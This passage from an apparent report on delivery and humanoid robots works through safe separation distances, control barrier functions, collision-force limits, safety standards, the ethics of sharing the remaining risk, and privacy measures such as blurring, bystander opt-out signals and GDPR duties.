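The robot can easily keep 2.38 m from someone straight ahead, because it can slow down as they come closer. Nobody can pass it at that distance, though, because the pavement is only 1.8 m wide. If the robot keeps to the wall, it leaves 1.2 m of pavement, so an adult 0.5 m wide (an invented figure) walking along the kerb is at most 0.7 m away. From there the adult could turn and step into the robot's path.

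The robot can instead treat the gap as given and work out how fast it may go. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a\,t_r)^2 + 2aS} - a\,t_r - v_h.$$

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) and *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) both turn the distance into a speed limit in this way, with a margin for the sensors. For the delivery robot, the results are:

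| Gap to the person | Highest speed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.38 m | 1.5 m/s | Somebody is well ahead. |
| 0.88 m | 0.5 m/s | Somebody is close. |
| 0.70 m | 0.35 m/s | The adult passes along the kerb. |
| 0.50 m | 0.17 m/s | The wheelchair user passes along the kerb. |
| 0.32 m | 0 m/s | The person could reach the robot before it reacts. |

The robot has to pass the adult very slowly. For the wheelchair user, it might as well stop against the wall until they have gone by, which delays it by a few seconds.

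A company might object that this is too cautious, because a robot that measured $v_h$, the person's speed towards it, could pass faster. For an adult who walks past in a straight line, $v_h$ is nearly zero. Passing faster is reasonable near a person who walks steadily, but a measurement only gives a person's present direction, and a six-year-old can change direction in one step.

The figure of 1.6 m/s is also too low for a running child. If the child runs at 3 m/s (an invented figure), the robot needs 3.71 m at full speed. A robot that had allowed only 2.38 m would still be moving at 0.78 m/s when the child reached it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard, says that designers who use the data in ISO 13855 should consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. Although the child on the pavement is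 not an intended user, the company should apply the same check to bystanders, and use the higher speed whenever its detector reports a child or cannot distinguish a child from an adult.

### Keeping the limit at every instant

Factories often divide the floor into zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot works at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they reach the red one. These rules are simple to check, but a robot that changes speed in steps either slows down earlier than it needs to or brakes sharply at a boundary.

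A control barrier function gives a smoother limit. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of the method in the 2010s and applied it early on to cruise control in cars. The engineer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the delivery robot, with $d$ as the current gap to the person, a natural choice is

$$h = d - S(v_r),$$

the room the robot has minus the room it needs at its current speed. The software then accepts only commands that satisfy

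$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer sets. The left side is the rate at which the spare room changes. If there is plenty of it, the inequality lets it shrink quickly. As $h$ approaches zero it must shrink more and more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If $h$ starts at zero or above and the inequality always holds, $h$ can never become negative.

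For a robot and a person moving towards each other, differentiating $h$ gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -(v_h + v_r) - u\left(t_r + \frac{v_h + v_r}{a}\right),$$

where $u$ is the robot's acceleration, negative when it brakes. Suppose the robot is at 1.5 m/s, the adult approaches at 1.6 m/s and $\alpha$ is 1 per second (an invented setting). The term in brackets is then 1.75 seconds, and the inequality has these effects at different gaps:

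- At 5.48 m the spare room is 3.1 m, and the robot may keep its speed.
- At 3.38 m the spare room is 1 m, and the robot must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more.
- At 2.38 m there is no spare room, and it must brake at 1.77 m/s² or more.

The last figure is below the 2 m/s² that the brakes can deliver, so the robot can obey the inequality. This calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly, but $S$ includes a reaction time because they don't. A larger $\alpha$ would let the robot brake later and harder.

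Engineers usually install the inequality as a filter. Many times a second, the filter changes the acceleration that the planner outputs by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality. It works like a runtime enforcer, but it acts close to the motors and fast enough to prevent a collision.

The guarantee is weakest once the robot has stopped. If the adult keeps walking towards it, the gap shrinks, and the robot could satisfy the inequality only by reversing, perhaps into someone behind it. Engineers therefore have to treat a stationary robot as safe, although people can still trip over it. The guarantee also depends on the values of $v_h$ and $a$, so it fails if a child runs faster than the assumed speed or a wet pavement weakens the braking. The filter cannot protect a person the sensors have missed.

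### When the robot touches someone

A robot that moves among people will touch someone sooner or later, so engineers also limit how hard it can hit. The calculation treats the body as a spring. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ has absorbed $F^2/(2k)$ of energy. The energy available in a collision is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed of impact and $\mu$ combines the mass of the robot, $m_r$, with the mass of the part of the body it hits, $m_h$:

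$$\mu = \frac{m_r\, m_h}{m_r + m_h}.$$

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays below a limit $F_{\max}$:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* derives the robot's speed limit from the same quantities. The limits for each region of the body are set out in ISO/TS 15066 and come from a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find out when pressure began to hurt. The permitted pressure for each place is the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Three quarters of the readings were lower, so a robot pressing at the limit would cause most of the volunteers at least slight pain. The specification includes a warning that the figures rest on a single study.

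Suppose the force limit is 200 N, the stiffness is 20,000 N/m and the moving part of an adult's body weighs 40 kg (all invented figures). The 40 kg robot may then hit the adult at no more than 0.32 m/s, about a fifth of its full speed. The table compares the adult with a child whose whole body weighs 20 kg (also an invented figure).

| Person | Force limit | Highest impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who can be pushed back | 200 N | 0.32 m/s |
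| Adult against the wall | 200 N | 0.22 m/s |
| Child, with the adult's limit | 200 N | 0.39 m/s |
| Child, with half the limit | 100 N | 0.19 m/s |
| Child against the wall, with half the limit | 100 N | 0.11 m/s |

With the adult's force limit, the formula allows the robot to hit the child at a higher speed than it could hit the adult. The arithmetic is correct, because a lighter body moves away more easily and so absorbs less energy at the point of contact. But the formula leaves out the risk that the child then falls under the robot or into the road. An engineer who adjusted the formula only for the child's weight would make the robot more dangerous to children. Making it safer would also require a lower force limit.

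The Mainz study included no children, so it does not provide that lower limit. A robot's front edge that would hit an adult in the shin may also hit a small child in the chest. A frail adult's brittle bones may break at a force that a healthy volunteer would find only painful, and people with nerve damage may not feel pain before they are injured. Someone with poor balance may be unharmed by the push but break a hip in the fall, so the company would have to test for falls separately.

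A person against a wall can't move away, so their body absorbs all of the robot's energy. The motors may then keep pushing, so the robot also has to detect the contact and back off. ISO/TS 15066 sets stricter limits on this kind of clamping than on a brief knock.

Engineers can use the distance and force limits together, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) aims to treat both in a single way. When an adult is 0.7 m away, the separation formula allows the robot to move at up to 0.35 m/s and the force formula allows up to 0.32 m/s, so a robot that passes at 0.3 m/s meets both limits. If its brakes fail and it hits the adult while he is standing still, the impact stays within the force limit. If he steps into its path at 1.6 m/s, they collide at 1.9 m/s, about six times the speed the force formula allows. Slowing the robot further would barely reduce the collision speed, because most of it comes from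 the adult's own movement.

A push that stays within the force limit and leaves no bruise can still violate the right of the adult on the pavement, because he has not agreed to any contact. A factory worker, by contrast, is paid and has some say, through an employer or a union, over how the robot is used. The 2024 ISO draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Engineers can work with that definition, but a manufacturer cannot waive a bystander's right. The company's specification should therefore count every contact the robot causes as a failure and use the force limit only to make such failures less harmful.

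### Standards for robots in public places

Safety standards are voluntary, but regulators, courts and buyers use them to judge whether a manufacturer has been careful, and EU product law gives some of them legal weight. For a long time, none of them suited delivery robots on pavements.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the separate ISO/TS 15066 in its 2025 revision (OEM Magazine, 2025). *Robotics* (ISO, 2025), the first part of that revision, excludes places that the public, people of all ages or adults who are not at work can access. The most detailed published limits on distance and force were therefore not written for pedestrians.

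ISO 13482:2014, on personal care robots, was the closest alternative, but Pericle Salvini and colleagues found in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that it lacked requirements to protect pedestrians. The revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in general and was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The 2024 draft added sections on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and it has sections on collisions and on making people aware of a robot's presence. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, and it excludes autonomous cargo carriers because another standard is meant to cover them.

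That standard is IEC 63281-2-2, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it is the closest match to the delivery robot. The 2025 draft, *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters*, applies to driverless carriers on public roads and in places such as shopping malls and airports. According to VDE Verlag, it also covers vehicles that an authorised person operates remotely, as the delivery company's employee can. The IEC approved it in May 2025 to go forward as a final draft, and publication was planned for 18 August 2026.

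The IEC draft has sections on collision avoidance, braking, audible warnings to third parties and a mode for driving among pedestrians. It sorts collisions into injury levels by the vehicle's speed and mass, and links the required reliability of the safety functions to kinetic energy. That approach suits the delivery robot, whose energy falls from 45 joules at 1.5 m/s to 5 joules at 0.5 m/s. But two vehicles with the same mass and speed can cause very different injuries if one has a padded front and the other a metal corner. The draft also has a table of "permissible" injury levels, so the committee has to decide how badly a robot may hurt someone who never agreed to encounter it. Manufacturers and test laboratories know how to measure injuries, but that gives them no special authority to decide which injuries other people must accept.

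Rules for how robots should behave on footpaths are at an earlier stage. ISO's *Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) gives an overview of automated vehicles and devices that share kerbsides and paths with people. In May 2024, ISO registered a proposal for a companion, *Public-area mobile robot behaviour on human pathways*. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, is intended to set common requirements for factory and service robots. It states that people of any age or ability may use service robots, which is a better starting point than the healthy adults in the Mainz study.

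### Humanoids and the people who watch them

In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that the staff reacted slowly. The month before, a robot at a school sports day in the same region fell over seconds into a performance and threw kung-fu kicks at the performers, who backed away.

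These two press reports are based on viral videos, so they don't measure how often humanoids hurt people. Measuring that would require counting both the injuries and the people who had been near the robots. Still, the Xinjiang kick was a failure that a distance limit could have prevented, whether the robot was acting on its own or a member of staff was controlling it. The kick was part of the show, so the organisers knew how far the leg could reach, and they let a child stand inside that distance.

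One commenter on the video blamed the boy for not moving when everybody else did. In Hohfeld's terms, this assumes the boy had a duty to get out of the robot's way. A spectator may be unwise to stand close, but the people who stage the show owe him a duty to keep the robot from kicking him.

Humanoids also complicate the separation distance. A wheeled robot is no longer a danger once it stops, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop can make it fall. The safe gap therefore has to include the length of its body as well as the reach of its limbs. The robot may also have to keep its motors running even when someone is asking it to stop. The problem is more urgent because a fairground or a school could afford a humanoid. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives the G1's price as $16,000.

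ISO began work on these robots because no ISO safety standard covered self-balancing industrial robots, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026. It is reportedly due by 2028. This is consistent with *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, in which Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. ISO has given no publication date, and committees can miss their timetables.

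Even if ISO finishes the standard on time, it will not cover cases like that of the boy in Xinjiang, because it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. For other settings, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, so a lack of interest in collisions does not explain the lag.

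### Sharing the risk that remains

Distance and force limits reduce the risk of injury, but any moving robot still poses some risk, and somebody has to decide who bears it. If a company only minimizes the total risk, most of what remains may fall on one person who gains nothing from the robot.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving stated in its ninth rule, published in 2017, that people who take part in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The same rule forbids programming software to choose between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, though the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under another rule, a car should accept damage to property if this prevents an injury to a person.

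The commission had cars in mind, and on a road it can be unclear who is involved in creating the risk, since a second driver also creates some. It is much clearer on the pavement. The company creates the risk and earns money from it, the customer asked for the delivery, and the three people walking by did none of these things. Nobody rides in the robot, so the only things on board that could be sacrificed are the robot itself and the meal it is carrying.

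European drone law uses a similar category. It treats people as "uninvolved persons" unless they are both taking part in the flight and aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions, so a warning sign does not turn a crowd into participants. Under one set of rules for small drones, the pilot must keep the drone at least 30 m from uninvolved people, or 5 m if it is in a low-speed mode. The delivery robot cannot keep even 5 m from the people it passes on a pavement 1.8 m wide. But it can still slow down when it is closer to people, and its rules can adopt the principle that people do not accept a risk merely by being there.

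A planner can apply such principles when choosing a path. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues built one for self-driving cars in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). For each possible path, it estimates the risk to each person nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever would be worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and do not exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

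They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios as well as in a few selected ones. These tests are good evidence that a working planner can apply all five principles together in varied traffic. Much earlier writing on the ethics of self-driving cars had considered only single dilemmas. The tests are not evidence that the estimated risks match the injuries that would happen on a real road. Designers also still have to choose how much weight to give each principle and where to set the maximum risk.

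A limit on each person's risk can rule out the path with the lowest total risk. Suppose a technician from the delivery company is walking beside the robot during a trial when its brakes weaken on a slope, with the adult and the child ahead. The table gives invented figures for each person's chance of serious injury, in millionths.

| Path | Technician | Adult | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
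| Straight on | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Towards the kerb | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Towards the technician | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

If only the total counts, the robot goes straight on. Suppose the company also sets a cap of 4 for any bystander and 10 for trained staff who have agreed to take part in trials. Going straight on gives the child 6, and steering towards the kerb gives the adult 5, so both paths exceed the bystander cap. Because the robot may not exceed a cap to reduce the total, it steers towards the technician, even though that path has the highest total.

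The extra 3 millionths of risk matter because they fall on a person with rights of his own. A cap of 10 is fair to the technician only if he knew about this risk and could refuse the work without losing his job. The company should also have given the planner a fourth path, into the wall, which would wreck the robot but might endanger nobody. If every path exceeds a cap, the robot has to take the least bad one. The company should then treat the event as a fault in its planning, since the robot should not have been on that slope with those brakes.

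The risk cap should be the same for the child and the adult. But a collision at a given speed is likely to hurt the child more, so the robot has to slow down further or stay further away to keep the child's risk below 4. This does not conflict with the German ban on choosing victims by age, because the extra caution does not move the danger onto someone else.

A cap for each encounter also says little about a person who meets many robots. If a resident passes 20 robots a day and each encounter carries the full 4 millionths, the chance of serious injury over a year is about

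$$20 \times 365 \times \frac{4}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.029,$$

or nearly 3%, which nobody would accept for the sake of other people's dinners. A cap that is tolerable in a rare emergency is far too high for an ordinary delivery. What matters to the resident is the total over a year from every company's robots, but the companies could add that up for a particular person only by recognising them each time they went by. It is better to set the ordinary limit low enough for whoever lives on the busiest route, so that no robot needs to know who they are.

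## How limits on sensing protect people's privacy

A delivery robot has to detect a child before it can slow down, so the sensors that keep people physically safe also collect information about them. Engineers can limit what a robot collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it, but most of these limits make the robot slower, less useful or harder to check.

### Why a robot differs from a fixed camera

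Perlo and colleagues worry more about robots than about security cameras because robots move and carry several kinds of sensor. Both differences matter more once a company stores the data. If the delivery company stored every video with its time and place, it could find the same adult outside his home on Monday and outside a clinic on Tuesday.

Combining data from different sensors can also identify someone whom no single sensor would. For example, a camera might film two people talking while a microphone picks up a name and the satellite receiver records the street.

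Amazon says its household robot, Astro, sends mapping information to the company's cloud, which creates and stores a map of the home. The map contains no pictures or video from the robot, but it still shows the layout of rooms that few strangers enter.

Someone elsewhere, such as an employee on a radio link, may also be watching through the robot's cameras, unseen by people nearby. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that people who meet a robot may not know which company owns it, or whether a remote operator or software is directing it.

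### Judging a flow of information by its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people can have privacy to lose even on a public pavement, where anyone can see them. They keep their privacy when information about them flows as the norms of its setting allow. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the Gap* that a flow can break these norms through what it reveals or how widely the information spreads. The norms depend on the setting, the roles of the people involved and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which information is passed on. For example, a patient shares a test result with a doctor in confidence.

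Suppose the robot has blocked the wheelchair user's way and sends live video of her to the employee. The table compares this flow with a possible later one, in which the company passes a copy of the video to a software firm.

| | Live view | Copy for training software |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The employee on the radio link | The software firm |
| Information | Her position, chair and face | Her position, chair and face |
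| Condition | Only until she has got past | For as long as the firm likes |

The live view fits the norms of a pavement fairly well, because people there look at one another to get past, though the employee does not need to see her face. The copy reveals nothing more about her, but it goes to a new recipient under a new condition, and neither fits any norm of the pavement.

The theory is less helpful where a setting has no established norms. Wang and colleagues say that nobody has yet defined the transmission principles for wearable cameras that can record anywhere, and the same is true of pavement robots. If nobody decides which new flows of information are acceptable, the habits of the companies that put robots on the pavement will become the norms. The formal analysis of privacy described earlier also leaves out context, so a specification should list, for each kind of data, who may receive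 it and on what condition.

### Collecting less

The most reliable way to limit sensing is to leave a sensor out. Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025), in *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, used the humanoid robot ARI as a receptionist at a Norwegian university college and physically covered all its cameras. No software fault can make a covered camera record people, and anyone can check that the cover is in place.

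ARI could do its job without cameras because it mainly presented information on a screen. The delivery robot has to detect people, but it could use lidar, which measures distances with laser light and does not photograph faces. If lidar alone could not distinguish a child from an adult, the robot would have to assume that anyone might run at 3 m/s. With a gap of 2.38 m, its highest safe speed would fall from 1.5 m/s to 0.9 m/s. Without a microphone, the robot could not record conversations, but it also could not hear someone say "don't film me", so the company would have to provide another way to object, such as a button.

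Lowering a camera's resolution protects the nearest people least, and it affects the detection of distant people first. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) measured how large faces appear in a phone camera's picture of 1280 by 960 pixels. A face was 215 pixels tall at 1 m and 23 pixels tall at 10 m, and the paper's detector needed about 20. With a quarter of the width and height, the detector would work only up to about 2.5 m, but the delivery robot needs 3.71 m to stop for a running child. A face 1 m away would still be 54 pixels tall, which may be enough to recognise someone. A robot that looks for whole bodies can manage with fewer pixels, but lowering the resolution would still affect its detection of distant people first.

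### Processing, blurring and deleting on the robot

The robot's enforcer needs only facts such as "child, 3 m ahead", so the robot can extract these itself and discard the images at once. Extracting them takes computing power. On the phone that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou used, face detection alone reached its limit at eight people, with 30 images a second. A robot that fell behind in a crowd would react later, and each extra tenth of a second adds 31 cm to the distance it needs at full speed. Detecting people should therefore take priority over every other task, including blurring. Discarding the images also means the company loses video that it could use to improve its detector.

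Processing on the robot is not enough when an employee has to see the street. Blurring hides faces from the employee, but anyone the detector misses stays visible. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou use an ordinary blur as a demonstration and say that engineers could replace it with an irreversible method. They also warn that a vision-language model might identify someone from clothing, body shape or surroundings. In a small neighbourhood, a wheelchair may identify its owner as reliably as her face does.

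It would be safer to hide everything except the ground and the outlines of obstacles. The employee could then steer around the wheelchair user but could not see that she was waving for help or looked frightened.

Deletion limits the harm from data the robot has already collected, but it also removes evidence. An earlier section dealt with the conflict between a person's objection and the record of a collision. For routine checks, the company can keep entries without pictures, such as when the robot detected an adult and how far away the person was. These entries do not help if the detector was wrong.

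### Limiting who watches and who overhears

MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the bathroom pictures from a robot vacuum cleaner reached social media through gig workers who labelled images for an outside contractor. A company therefore has to limit access by outside firms as well as by its own employees. The delivery company should let employees view live video only when the robot needs help, stop them copying it and log every viewing. If employees had to give a reason before looking, the wheelchair user would wait longer, so the company could open the video at once and review the reason afterwards.

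A robot can also reveal information by speaking. If the delivery robot announces "your prescription has arrived" at a customer's door, the neighbours may hear. Here the customer needs protection from bystanders. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven tested a way to provide it in *For You, Not for Everyone* (November 2026).

Forty adults from a university community took a short Japanese lesson from a small robot tutor. Partway through, a research assistant came in and sat about 2 m away. The robot then made two scripted rude remarks, one about the learner's pronunciation and one about their handwriting. For 20 learners, it spoke the remarks aloud. For the other 20, it scanned the room, turned its body and screen away from the assistant, asked the learner to look, and showed the remarks silently. Learners then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

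| Average rating | Spoken aloud | Shown privately |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
| Robot's social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Learner's embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it does not show whether the private screen reduced embarrassment. Some learners were embarrassed by the rudeness itself, which the screen did not change.

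The researchers assigned learners to the two groups alternately instead of at random, and they did not measure how much the assistant could hear or read. The ratings therefore show that learners thought the robot considered their privacy, but not that the remarks stayed private. The robot also had to analyse the assistant's face to distinguish the assistant from the learner. It did this locally and deleted the learner's profile afterwards, but it still protected the learner by sensing more about the assistant, who was a bystander. The delivery robot can avoid this extra sensing by saying only "delivery" to everyone.

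### Three ways to signal a preference

The company chooses all the controls described so far. BLINDSPOT, from December 2025, gives bystanders a way to choose for themselves. It runs on a Google phone and blurs a person's face at their request, before the phone stores or sends the video. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built three ways to make the request:

- **Gesture:** The person swipes a hand across their face from left to right to ask for blurring, and from right to left to cancel it. The software compares the hand's movement over 300 milliseconds with the width of the face in the picture, so people further away don't need a bigger swipe.
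- **Light:** The person wears a small LED on their chest. It flashes an 18-bit message that includes a check for errors, and the software looks for it only below each face.
- **Radio tag:** The person sends their choice by Bluetooth. The tag then uses ultra-wideband, a precise way of locating things by radio, so that the phone can match its position to a face. Later requests skip this step while the face stays in view.

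The table gives the share of attempts in which the software responded correctly.

| | Gesture | Light | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest distance tested | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Standing, normal indoor light | 90–100% | 85–100% | 85–100% |
| Standing, bright light | 90% | 65–85% | Not tested |
| Walking | 90% | 80–90% | 95–100% |
| Six people moving about | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Delay | 0.15–0.28 s | 0.6–0.75 s | About 2 s |

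Each figure for one person comes from 20 attempts, so a single failure changes it by five percentage points. Only the gesture caused false alarms, in up to 9% of trials with six people moving. The bright-light test used 1,000 lux, which is closer to an overcast day than to direct sun, so the light might work less well on a sunny pavement. The researchers did not test the tag in different lighting because radio does not depend on lighting, but the phone still has to find the face in the picture.

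The delays matter more on a moving robot. The adult and the robot approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so they get 6.2 m closer in the two seconds the tag needs. The gesture is faster but works only within 3 m, and the robot may have filmed the adult for more than two seconds before they are that close. The robot could hold its video for a few seconds before storing or sending it, so that a late request would still count, but an employee steering by that video can't wait that long.

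### Preventing a false request

Someone could also try to signal on another person's behalf, for instance by standing in front of the adult and cancelling his request. BLINDSPOT therefore estimates the distance twice, once from the size of the face in the picture and once from the size of the hand or light, or from the radio signal. If the estimates differ by more than 10%, the software rejects the request.

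With the adult 3 m away, this check rejects a stranger's hand at 2 m but accepts one at 2.9 m. For a gesture, the software then picks the face nearest the hand, which a stranger standing beside the adult could exploit. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou report no results from staged attacks and leave recorded or faked signals to later work.

The same check could reject a child's request. If the child's face were 15% shorter than an adult's (an invented figure), the software would place the child about 18% too far away. If the child wore a tag, the tag's true distance would then fall outside the 10% margin, and the software would ignore the request. The problem may be smaller with a gesture, because the child's hand is smaller too.

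### Who has to make the effort

A privacy safeguard can work perfectly and still place the burden on the wrong person. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten researchers and designers and ten users of camera glasses about 12 ways to protect bystanders. One user objected that relying on bystanders' gestures transfers the burden of protection to the victim. None of the ten users chose gestures for public places, while 80% of both groups chose a visible recording light. The users' preference for a light may partly reflect their own convenience as owners of camera glasses.

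The wheelchair user on the pavement may be unable to make the gesture because she needs both hands for her chair, and the child may not know it. The adult could buy a tag, but no common standard requires every company's robots to respond to it. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou found that four of the five people who tried their system liked the tag best, but that is weak evidence that people would buy one to walk past a delivery robot.

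The company can blur everyone from the start and use signals only to lift the blur, so that people don't have to ask for privacy. If the robot then misses 10% of signals, ten in every hundred people who ask to be visible stay blurred, rather than ten in every hundred who ask for privacy being left visible. The robot could still expose someone by detecting a gesture they didn't make, so the company should not use the gesture to lift the blur.

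### What bystanders say they want

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 293 people in China about being near someone else's camera glasses. Depending on the setting, 65–90% said they would take some defensive action, most often avoiding the camera. These bystanders wanted more control over data sharing and more say before recording began than the survey's 232 actual or potential wearers were willing to give. Only 41% of bystanders thought the glasses' small recording light was sufficient, and 72% wanted a sound. One person interviewed later asked what use it was to know about a recording without being able to stop it.

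Most survey respondents had degrees, and they were predicting their own behaviour. A delivery robot is also easier to notice than a pair of glasses. But bystanders who see the robot still can't tell who will receive the video, so they may well want the same control over sharing.

There is less evidence from robots themselves. Of the 35 people who used the ARI receptionist, 85% answered positively about privacy, but several wanted the robot to state its privacy assurances more clearly. Oruma and colleagues had asked them for consent and covered the cameras, so the result does not show how passers-by feel about a robot that films them. Participants also pointed out that the screen was too high for wheelchair users, who might miss a privacy notice on it.

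### A home humanoid and its remote operator

A guest in someone's home has even less control than a pedestrian. NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, stands 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, according to *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026). It is meant for chores such as folding laundry, but *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported in February that it still needed help, which comes from a person who controls the robot remotely. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive expected remote operators to do most of the work at first.

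The operator sees the home through the robot, within limits that the owner can set. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can choose when an operator may take control and which rooms the robot may not enter under remote control. 1X also promises to blur anyone who does not wish to appear on video. The company wants the operator's sessions to produce recordings as well as help with the chore, because NEO learns from data it gathers in the home, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

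These controls mostly belong to the owner. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual placing the order, who states that they have read and consent to the privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to turn personal information into anonymous statistics for its lawful business purposes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that people who do not want to help improve NEO can opt out.

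The promise to blur "anyone" could cover people who did not order the robot, such as a visiting child or a cleaner, but somebody has to tell the robot that these people object. In practice, a guest may only be able to ask the host to use the app, or leave, and a cleaner who leaves may lose a day's pay.

1X could give guests a choice by blurring everyone who hasn't agreed to be visible, showing clearly when an operator is connected, and letting anyone present end the session. An operator folding laundry needs to see where people are but doesn't need to identify them. However, a mischievous guest could end a session and interrupt the chores.

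### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers video in which a person is identifiable, even if the robot keeps it only briefly. It exempts purely personal or household activity. This exemption may apply to some of what NEO's owner does, but not to 1X or the delivery company.

A company needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. The delivery company's contract covers only the customer, and walking past a robot is not valid consent, so the company would probably rely on its legitimate interests. To do so, it must have a real interest and need the processing to pursue it, and that interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people on video, especially children. Detecting people to avoid hitting them should meet this test easily. Keeping video of their faces to train software is harder to justify if blurred or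 staged video would do. People can also object to this processing, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data that a company uses to identify people. According to the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but it can become health data if the company uses it to infer something about the person's health.

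People must also be told who is collecting their data, for what purpose and for how long. The guidelines recommend a short sign that people can read before they enter the filmed area, with full details elsewhere. But a robot's filmed area moves with it. If its cameras can show a face at 10 m and people can read its sign at 2 m (an invented figure), it films the approaching adult for about 2.6 seconds before he can read the sign. The child may not be able to read it. The company could add a sound and post signs along the route, but a robot that beeps at everyone would annoy people nearby.

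Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* shows how much easier it is to protect privacy indoors. Cognite, a software company, tells visitors that the robot redacts data before storing it, so the company generally keeps no identifiable images. The notice also tells everyone to stay at least 2 m from the robot and prohibits minors near it. These rules would not work on a pavement 1.8 m wide, where people could not keep that distance and children have a right to walk.

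The third requirement is data protection by design and by default. Whoever decides why and how to use the data, usually the operator, must build in suitable safeguards, taking account of cost and risk, and by default process only the data that each purpose needs. The robot should therefore arrive with short storage times set and blurring switched on. The GDPR only encourages manufacturers to help, so before buying a robot, an operator should check that its sensors can be turned off and its data deleted.

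### When the police ask for footage

Police may want a robot's video because the robot passed a crime or because somebody attacked it. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that the delivery company Serve Robotics had shared footage with the Los Angeles police that showed an attempt to steal one of its robots. The footage could also show pedestrians who had nothing to do with the attempted theft.

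In terms of contextual integrity, giving the video to the police sends it to a new recipient with the power to arrest people. If a law obliges the company to hand over footage, that law also provides the lawful basis for doing so under the GDPR. If the police only ask, the company needs another basis and has to consider everyone in the video. It should normally require a written order that names a time and place, blur people who are not relevant, and publish how many requests it receives. If a child is missing, it could hand over the footage at once and review the decision afterwards.

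A company cannot hand over video it never kept. But it has to set its deletion times in advance, because deleting footage after a request arrives may be a crime.

Police could also want a robot to gather new evidence. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who feared that officers with a warrant could have an operator take control of NEO and search a wallet while the owner was out. This scenario is hypothetical, but deleting stored data would not prevent it. 1X could make such a search harder by requiring someone at home to approve each session on the robot itself, though a court might still order the company to change the software.

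### Whether message-scanning duties could reach robots

A proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material could allow routine monitoring without a particular suspect. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission's May 2022 proposal covers communication services, app stores and services that store users' content. The original version would have let authorities order these services to scan messages.

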